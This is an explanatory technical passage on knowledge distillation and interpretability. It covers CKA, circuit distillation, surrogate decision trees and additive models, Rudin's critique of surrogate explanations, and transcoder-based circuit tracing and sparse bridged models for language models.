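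A student trained to match one of its teacher's layers can still differ from the teacher in the others. In Ojha's colour experiment, matching a middle layer raised the student's consistency only from 71.3 to 72.2 per cent, while ordinary distillation raised it to 82.1. Matching deeper layers worked better, presumably because fewer later layers were then free to differ. However, hidden-layer matching did best on the digits with coloured backgrounds, at 97.1 per cent, and it made VGG-11 students the most vulnerable to their teacher's adversarial images.

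Matching hidden layers can also interfere with learning the task. In Kannangara and Dutta's tests, it reduced the scores of a Qwen student with about half a billion parameters from 75.5 to 49.9 on familiar questions and from 40.9 to 2.4 on unfamiliar ones. The smaller DeBERTa student's scores did not collapse.

*A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) distinguishes methods that match representations, as FitNets does, from relational methods, which preserve how the teacher relates examples to one another. Relational comparisons avoid the problem of unequal widths. Even if no unit in the student corresponds to any unit in the teacher, both networks may represent two pictures of dogs similarly and a dog and a truck differently.

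### What CKA measures

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, turns this idea into a number. Suppose X and Y hold the activity of two layers, with one row for each of the same m inputs. The table K = XXᵀ records how similar the first network's activity is for every pair of inputs, and L = YYᵀ does the same for the second. CKA measures how well the two tables agree:

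CKA = tr(KHLH) / √(tr(KHKH) × tr(LHLH))

H is a matrix that subtracts averages, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. CKA ranges from 0 to 1. Reordering the units, rotating the activity space or scaling all the activity by the same factor doesn't change CKA, so it excludes some of the differences that don't affect a network's function.

Two layers can differ in an important way even when their CKA is close to 1, because CKA gives the most weight to the units that vary most. Suppose a teacher's layer has one unit that is always 10 or −10 and another that is always 1 or −1, and four inputs produce the four combinations. A student that has only the large unit gets a CKA of 0.99995. If the teacher's answer depends entirely on the small unit, the student lacks the information it needs to reproduce that answer.

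CKA also describes a layer's activity only on the inputs tested. It doesn't show how earlier layers produced that activity or which parts of it later layers use. Two networks can also have similar activity just because they see the same inputs and learn the same task, so a score means little without a control.

Ojha and colleagues did include a control. They measured CKA at seven matching points in ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 on 100 pictures. The distilled student's layers were more like the teacher's than the control's were, although the loss compared only the outputs. Ordinary distillation even raised the similarity more than training the student to match a hidden layer did. When the teacher was a transformer, similarity showed almost no increase except at the output. Matching outputs can therefore make hidden layers more similar too, at least when the two networks have related designs.

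### Aligning chosen circuits

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, used CKA as a training target for individual attention heads. The teacher was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and the students had 1 and 3 billion. In the main task, a model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the contents of one of them. Earlier research had identified the heads responsible for this. The method works as follows:

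1. Use path patching, a form of patching that follows specific connections, to find the heads that matter for the task.
2. Ablate each of these heads in both models, and pair each student head with the teacher head whose removal has the most similar effect on accuracy.
3. Train only the paired student heads, with the loss L = L_task + λ Σ(1 − CKA), where the sum covers all the pairs.

L_task is the cross-entropy with the teacher's answers, and λ sets the weight of the alignment term. The teacher was 85 per cent accurate. The table shows the students' accuracy.

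| Training | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 68% | 72% |
| All weights, teacher's answers | 75% | 78% |
| All weights, teacher's probabilities | 76% | 78% |
| Chosen heads, teacher's answers | 73% | 77% |
| The same, with random heads aligned | 58% | 63% |
| The same, with whole layers aligned | 74% | 79% |
| The same, with paired heads aligned | 77% | 82% |

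Aligning the paired heads gave the best result for both students, though the smaller student's lead of 1 point over ordinary distillation is too small to mean much on 1,000 test examples. Random pairing hurt performance, so aligning whole layers is the fairer comparison. Aligning the paired heads scored 3 points higher than that for both students.

Higher accuracy doesn't prove that the student has acquired the teacher's mechanism, so Wadhwa and colleagues examined the smaller student's heads on new prompts.

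| Measure | Before training | Teacher's answers only | Paired heads aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA between paired heads | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Attention to the correct object | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Correlation of patching scores with the teacher's | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

The rise in CKA is the weakest evidence, because training optimized it directly. Still, the rise was specific to the chosen pairs, and CKA with the teacher's other circuit heads stayed between 0.30 and 0.35. The other two measures were not part of the loss. After alignment, student heads attended more to the object in the relevant box, as their teacher counterparts do, although this was measured on only three pairs. The heads that had the largest effect when patched in the teacher also tended to have the largest effect in the student.

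This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than similar outputs or similar activity alone, because patching measures what each head contributes to the answer. But a correlation of 0.55 still leaves considerable differences. The pairing, which Wadhwa's group calls a heuristic, is also crude, since disrupting two heads can lower accuracy equally even if they do different jobs.

Circuit distillation requires access to the teacher's weights and a student that already has a weak version of the ability. It also requires a known circuit, so it can pass on only mechanisms researchers have already found in the teacher.

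## Can a network be distilled into a model that people can read?

A distilled neural network is smaller than its teacher but usually just as hard to understand. Researchers can instead train a model that people can read, such as a short decision tree, to imitate the teacher. This readable student is called a surrogate model, and *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) classes training one as a form of distillation.

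A surrogate can replace a network or explain it. If a bank uses a decision tree to approve or reject loans, the tree shows how each decision was made and only has to be accurate. If the bank keeps using the network and shows applicants the tree as an explanation, the tree also has to reflect how the network makes its decisions.

### Trepan

A decision tree classifies an input through a series of questions, such as "Is the patient over 60?" Each answer leads either to another question or to a leaf, which gives a class. Ordinary algorithms use the training data to choose the questions, but each question splits the data, leaving fewer examples for choosing the next one. With 303 patients, a branch four questions down has about 19 patients on average, too few to choose the next question well.

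Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, solved this problem by using a trained network to label more examples. Their algorithm, Trepan, works as follows:

1. Replace the labels of the training examples with the network's answers.
2. Start with a single leaf. At each step, expand the leaf with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the share of those inputs on which the tree agrees with the network.
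3. If fewer than 1,000 training examples arrive there, generate more that fit all the earlier answers on the path, and label them with the network.
4. Find the single question that best separates the classes, then try to improve it by turning it into an "m-of-n" question, which asks whether at least m of n conditions hold.
5. Stop dividing a branch when the network almost certainly gives the same answer throughout it, and stop altogether at 15 questions.

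For example, a leaf with a fidelity of 0.9 reached by 40 per cent of inputs scores 0.04, and one with a fidelity of 0.5 reached by 10 per cent scores 0.05. Trepan expands the second leaf first because the tree's predictions differ from the network's on more inputs there.

The table compares Trepan's trees with the better of two kinds of tree trained on the true labels. Promoters are stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins.

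| Task | Network | Trepan's tree | Tree trained on labels | Agreement of Trepan's tree with the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 74.6% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Votes in the US Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

Trepan's trees were more accurate than the others on all four tasks, though the difference was not significant for promoters. They were also small, with 9 to 12 questions on average, while a standard algorithm's tree had 155 for protein-coding DNA. Trepan uses only the network's top answers, so its trees learn from hard targets, without dark knowledge. The gain probably comes from having many more labelled examples, as in the model compression work of 2006.

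The agreement between tree and network is less impressive for some tasks than for others. If the two made their mistakes independently, they would agree on about 72 per cent of the heart patients and 81 per cent of the promoters. The actual agreement is clearly higher than this for heart disease, but only 5 points higher for promoters. The promoter tree also agrees with the true labels slightly more often than with the network, so it describes the data at least as well as it describes the network. Craven and Shavlik don't report how often the network agrees with trees trained on labels, which would have been a useful control.

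Trepan does not use the network's hidden units, and Craven and Shavlik point out that it would work on any other classifier. The tree therefore takes its answers, but not its structure, from the network.

### Soft decision trees

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used a kind of tree that gradient descent can train. Each inner node has a filter, which is a list of weights w with one weight per input, and a constant b. The probability of taking the right-hand branch is

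p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(w · x + b)))

where β controls how decisive the node is. Each leaf ℓ holds a fixed probability distribution Q over the classes, which doesn't depend on the input. The probability P of reaching a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities along its path. Training lowers the average cross-entropy between the target distribution and the leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf:

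L(x) = −Σ_ℓ P_ℓ(x) Σₖ Tₖ log Q_ℓ,ₖ

T is the target distribution. (The published formula has an extra logarithm, which seems to be a misprint, since it would apply to a negative number.) The method has four steps:

1. Train a neural network on the labelled data.
2. Mix its predictions with the true labels to make soft targets.
3. Choose the depth of the tree and train all its filters and leaves together on these targets. A penalty discourages nodes from sending nearly everything down one branch, and it gets weaker further down the tree.
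4. To classify a new input, use only the leaf with the highest path probability.

| Dataset | Network | Distilled tree | Tree trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.21% | 96.76% | 94.45% |
| Connect4 (final result of a game from the board position) | – | 80.60% | 78.63% |
| Letter (capital letters, from numerical measurements) | 95.9% (ensemble) | 81.0% | 78.0% |

Distillation closed about half of the gap on MNIST, but the distilled tree still misclassified 324 of 10,000 images, compared with 79 for the network. On Letter, distillation closed only about a sixth of the gap.

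A tree of depth 8 has 255 filters, but the eight on one path are enough to explain a single answer. When the data are images, people can view each filter as a picture. One filter in a smaller MNIST tree separates 3s from 8s by checking the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. The first filter in the Connect4 tree separates games played at the edges of the board from games played in the centre. But each MNIST filter has 784 weights, so eight of them are much harder to read than eight of Trepan's questions. If the data isn't spatial, people can't view the filters as pictures.

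Frosst and Hinton say the tree "works in a completely different way" from the network. They intend it as a replacement, so it doesn't need to reach its answers the way the network does. They don't report how often the two give the same answer, and nothing in the method makes the tree's filters correspond to the network's hidden units.

### Additive models

An additive model gives each input feature its own curve and adds up the results:

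F̂(x) = h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + …

People can plot each curve and see, for instance, how the predicted risk changes with age. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) trained such models as students to match the outputs of networks with two hidden layers of 512 units. For classification, the students matched the networks' logits. The table shows how well the networks and the students predicted the true answers.

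| Task | Measure | Network | Additive student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | typical error (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| Loan scores | typical error (lower is better) | 1.91 | 2.35 |
| MAGIC | AUC | 0.941 | 0.908 |
| Pneumonia | AUC | 0.822 | 0.822 |
| Credit risk | AUC | 0.794 | 0.794 |

The students matched the networks on the two tasks at the bottom but did much worse on bicycle rentals. A likely reason is that an additive model can't represent interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. The hour of the day, for example, probably affects rentals differently on working days and at weekends.

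An interaction can also disappear from the curves completely. In one test, the target function included the product x₁x₂, with both features ranging evenly from −1 to 1. When x₁ is 1, raising x₂ by 0.5 raises the product by 0.5, and when x₁ is −1, it lowers the product by 0.5. These effects average to zero across the values of x₁, so adding the product did not change the student's curve for x₂.

Tan and colleagues also checked whether the curves describe the network or just the data. They added 1 to the number of rentals in the training data whenever humidity was between 55 and 65, and retrained the network. The student's humidity curve then had a bump in that range. In another test, they trained a network on medical measurements that experts had sorted into ranges, such as normal and high. A student that saw only the original measurements still reproduced the steps between the ranges, which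 it could have learned only from the network's outputs.

These tests are good evidence that the curves describe the network's function. The tests don't concern its hidden layers, and Tan's group expected accurate networks to produce the same curves even if they used the features differently internally.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

The most obvious objection to surrogates is that they lose much of the accuracy that made the network worth training. On MNIST, the distilled tree made about four times as many errors as the network.

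In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. She argues that when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or number of past crimes, simple models often do about as well as complex ones. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped much more, because it led the team to errors in the data. Rudin also reports that a model with three rules predicts whether someone will be arrested again as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system used in US courts that needs more than 130 factors.

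Rudin's reply defends readable models rather than surrogates. If a simple model trained on the labels is as accurate as the network, nobody needs the network or an imitation of it. Surrogates are most useful when the simple model falls short but a tree trained on the network's predictions is better than one trained on the labels, as on Craven and Shavlik's heart data. The gap between simple models and networks is larger on images. Rudin accepts that interpretability is much harder even to define there, though she thinks researchers can build some forms of it into a network without losing accuracy.

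### Does repeated distillation give the same tree?

A tree-learning algorithm chooses its questions one at a time, from the top. If two questions are almost equally good, a slightly different transfer set can change which one it picks, and every question below may change too. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker warn in *Approximation Trees* (2018) that a surrogate tree may therefore reflect the particular examples used to build it more than the structure of the teacher.

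Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, measured how often distillation produces the same tree by distilling one fixed teacher 100 times, with new synthetic examples each time. The teacher was a random forest rather than a neural network, and the students were decision trees with at most three levels of questions. Two trees counted as the same if they used the same feature at every node. With 1,000 examples, the most common tree appeared in only 11 of the 100 runs on breast cancer data, and in 44 on mammography data.

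The solution in both papers is to generate more examples, which is cheap because the teacher labels them. Suppose the best candidate tree beats a rival by an average loss of d, and the difference in loss on single examples has a standard deviation of σ. To keep the chance that a fresh sample would favour the rival below α, the sample size n must satisfy

n > 2z²σ² / d²

where z is about 1.645 for α = 0.05. If σ is 0.5 and d is 0.01, this requires about 13,500 examples. Halving d to 0.005 raises the number to about 54,000. With several rivals, the method adds up their chances of winning and keeps the total below α.

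With up to 100,000 examples, the most common tree appeared in 94 runs on the breast cancer data and in all 100 on the mammography data. Adding examples also changed which model was most common. When the students were short lists of if-then rules for the mammography data, the list that was most common at first fell from 21 runs to 1, while another rose from 19 to 94.

This answers the objection well for small trees, but the required sample grows quickly as the student becomes more complex. It also deals only with randomness in the transfer set. Retraining the teacher on new data might still lead to a different tree, and the 2022 paper notes that only more real data can reduce that variation. The alternative trees for breast cancer used closely related features, such as the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei, so many of them probably made similar predictions. Even if a stable procedure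 picks the same tree each time, that doesn't prove that the teacher relies on radius rather than perimeter.

The earlier paper adds that instability matters less for a tree that replaces the teacher. Such a tree makes its predictions by following the steps it displays, even if those steps were chosen partly by chance.

### The same answers for other reasons

Rudin mainly objects that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while using completely different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may use race only through features correlated with it, such as age and criminal history.

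An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a model predicts re-arrest for everyone with three or more past arrests. Two groups are equally large, and 80 per cent of group A but only 20 per cent of group B have that many. A surrogate that predicts re-arrest for everyone in group A and no one in group B agrees with the model 80 per cent of the time, even though the model does not receive group membership as an input.

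Rudin adds that an explanation can't be perfectly faithful, because it would then equal the original model and nobody would need the original. If a surrogate agrees with a model 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and users can't tell which. The claim that an explanation can't be perfectly faithful is too strong if "faithful" only means giving the same outputs. A short tree and a huge network could agree on every input, and the tree would still be useful because people can read it. But as with the two programs for adding whole numbers, perfect agreement would not show that the network follows the tree's steps.

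One reply is to use a surrogate to form hypotheses and test them on the original model. In the example, changing a person's group while keeping the same number of arrests changes the surrogate's answer but not the model's. Tan and colleagues ran such a test on a credit network. Based on lending rules, they expected one of the network's outputs to fall as the time since a person's latest loan increased, but the student's curve showed it rising. When they changed this feature in the network's own inputs, the output rose for 70 per cent of people. Such tests require access to the model, which the owner of a commercial system may refuse. They also show only which inputs matter, not the steps between input and output.

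Rudin suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. This is an accurate name for Trepan's trees and for Tan's curves.

### Reading a tree from the activations

A surrogate might recover more of a network's structure if the algorithm that builds it can use the hidden layers. Boix-Adserà proves that PAC-distillation algorithms, which can use a network's weights, can do this for some networks that compute a decision tree.

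Here is a small tree with 100 yes-or-no inputs, each 1 or 0:

- If x₁ is 1, the answer is x₂.
- If x₁ is 0, the answer is x₃.

The tree's intermediate steps are the conditions for reaching each node. The root's condition always holds. The conditions for the nodes below it are "x₁", "not x₁", "x₁ and x₂", "x₁ and not x₂", "not x₁ and x₃", and "not x₁ and not x₃". Each condition is 1 when it holds and 0 when it doesn't.

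A network with two ReLU units can compute this tree:

u₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

u₂ = max(0, x₃ − x₁)

f(x) = u₁ + u₂

The first unit is 1 only if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and the second is 1 only if x₃ is 1 and x₁ is 0.

The theorem requires the linear representation property, which means that a weighted sum of the network's activations gives each intermediate step:

w · φ(x) = AND(x), with ‖w‖ ≤ τ

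Here φ(x) is the list of all hidden activations, AND(x) is one of the conditions, and τ limits the size of the weights. The two-unit network doesn't have this property. Both units are 0 when x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1, 0, 0 and when they are 0, 0, 0, so no weighted sum of the units can recover x₁. The property holds if the network also has the units u₃ = x₁ and u₄ = 1, because then "not x₁" is u₄ − u₃, "x₁ and not x₂" is u₃ − u₁, and "not x₁ and not x₃" is u₄ − u₃ − u₂.

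The algorithm extracts the tree in two phases:

1. **Search.** Start with the empty condition, and extend it by each input and its opposite. Use linear regression to test which of these conditions the activations encode, keep those, and extend them in turn. Of the 200 conditions with one input, only "x₁" and "not x₁" pass in the four-unit network. Extending them gives 396 conditions with two inputs. The search therefore considers 597 conditions, including the empty one, out of a possible 20,001.
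2. **Assembly.** For each condition, estimate how often it holds while the network answers 1, minus how often it holds while the network answers 0. Then find the tree whose leaves best match these values. If the inputs are random, "x₁ and x₂" gets 0.25 and "x₁ and not x₂" gets −0.25. The four leaves of the correct tree have absolute values that add up to 1, which means complete agreement with the network. A tree that asked about x₃ on both sides would reach only 0.5, or 75 per cent agreement.

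The search stays manageable because a network with limited activations can encode only a limited number of such conditions with small weights, so the running time grows only polynomially (as a fixed power) with the number of inputs, the size of the tree and the other quantities. Without access to the activations, extracting the tree is NP-hard in general, so probably no efficient algorithm exists.

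The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The inputs and the output are binary.
- The network computes a small decision tree.
- Its activations encode every step of that tree, with weights that aren't too large.
- All inputs are equally likely. For other distributions, the time may double with each extra level of depth.

Boix-Adserà tested the method on networks trained to imitate random trees with 100 inputs, using five trees for each depth from 2 to 5. The search kept a fixed number of the best-fitting conditions at each level instead of using a pass mark. When it kept 200, it recovered all the trees of depth 2 to 4. Depth 5 required 1,000. At that setting, four of the five extracted trees were correct on all inputs and the fifth was correct on 97 per cent. The 1,000-condition search tried about 0.02 per cent of the possible conditions. With only 10 conditions per level, accuracy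 at depth 5 was 69 to 81 per cent.

The experiments show that trained networks can have the required property, but small trees generated all their training data. Boix-Adserà acknowledges that networks often learn functions that no small tree can express. There is a lot of evidence that networks encode many high-level features linearly, but the theorem requires them to encode every step of one particular tree that way. Photographs and text also don't consist of independent yes-or-no inputs.

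When the assumptions hold, the method recovers more of the network's structure than Trepan does, because each node in the tree corresponds to something in the activations. But this correspondence doesn't prove that the network uses those activations. In the four-unit example, the output is u₁ + u₂, so u₃ and u₄ have no effect on it. The extracted tree first tests x₁, although the network never uses a separate result for that test.

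### Replacing the layers of a language model

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic imitate the parts of a language model, since a decision tree is not expected to reproduce the whole. In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), they studied an 18-layer language model by replacing its feed-forward blocks with transcoders. A transcoder receives the same input as a block and learns to predict the block's output. It has many features, but training penalizes their use, so only a few are active at a time, and researchers can often tell what a feature represents from the text that activates it.

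The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, in which the features at each layer help to predict the output of that layer's block and all later ones:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} D_{k→ℓ} aₖ

Here aₖ is the list of feature activities at layer k, and D_{k→ℓ} is a matrix that turns them into a contribution to layer ℓ. Replacing the real outputs at every layer with these predictions gives a "replacement model". This distills the original model one component at a time, using its internal activity as the target.

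According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of this research, the replacement model with the largest transcoder has the same top prediction as the original model on 50 per cent of prompts. That is far above chance, but the replacement is a poor surrogate by Rudin's standard because its top prediction differs on the other half.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore use a local replacement model. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* explains that this model adds the transcoder's error back to each prediction. For example, if a block outputs 5 and the transcoder predicts 4.6, the local model adds a constant 0.4. Its output on that prompt then matches the original's exactly, but the match isn't evidence for the explanation because the correction guarantees it.

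The result is an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature affects later features and the final logits. *circuit-tracer*, a software library for making these graphs, also shows the errors as nodes, alongside the features and input tokens. These error nodes have measurable effects but no interpretation, so the more of the answer they account for, the less the graph explains. The method also keeps the model's attention patterns fixed, so the graph doesn't explain why the model moved information from one token to another.

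A transcoder has to match the model at every layer, so it has less freedom than a surrogate that matches only the final output. But it can still replace the model's steps with different ones. Suppose one block computes "A and B", and a later block combines this result with C. A cross-layer transcoder can instead use a single early feature for "A and B and C" that writes directly to the later block's output. Its prediction is correct, but the graph shows one step instead of the model's two.

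*Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports this kind of failure in a small artificial model whose true steps were known. Common penalties on the number of active features encouraged the failure. The post also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes implied very different circuits for the same behaviour, at most one of which can be accurate.

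A transcoder therefore provides a new set of parts, and researchers have to test in each case whether these correspond to the model's own. They can change a feature's activity in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. This is a stronger test than agreement on outputs, but a shortcut feature could still pass if it happens to affect the final answer in the right way.

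### Sparse models and bridges

In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the language model itself easier to read. They trained transformers with nearly all weights forced to zero, so each unit had only a few connections. For several simple tasks, such as closing a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, they then removed every part the model didn't need. The remaining circuits were small enough for people to follow step by step.

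Sparser weights gave simpler circuits but less capable models, and making the models larger improved this trade-off. However, the researchers had not found a way to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and widely used language models have billions.

A sparse model trained on text is a separate network, so its circuits explain only its own behaviour. To explain an existing dense model, in which most weights are not zero, Gao's group trained a sparse model alongside it with "bridges" between their layers. A bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, or the reverse. Training encourages the converted activations to match the other model's own, and the predictions to be good when one model's activations pass through a bridge and the other model finishes the computation.

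Bridges resemble the extra mapping in FitNets, but they connect the two models throughout and in both directions. Researchers can change a readable unit in the sparse model, send the change across a bridge and see whether the dense model responds as expected. Gao and colleagues reported some success with this on simple tasks and called the results preliminary. A successful test is evidence that the dense model represents the same quantity at that point. But each bridge is a learned function, and the two models could still compute that quantity differently in earlier layers.
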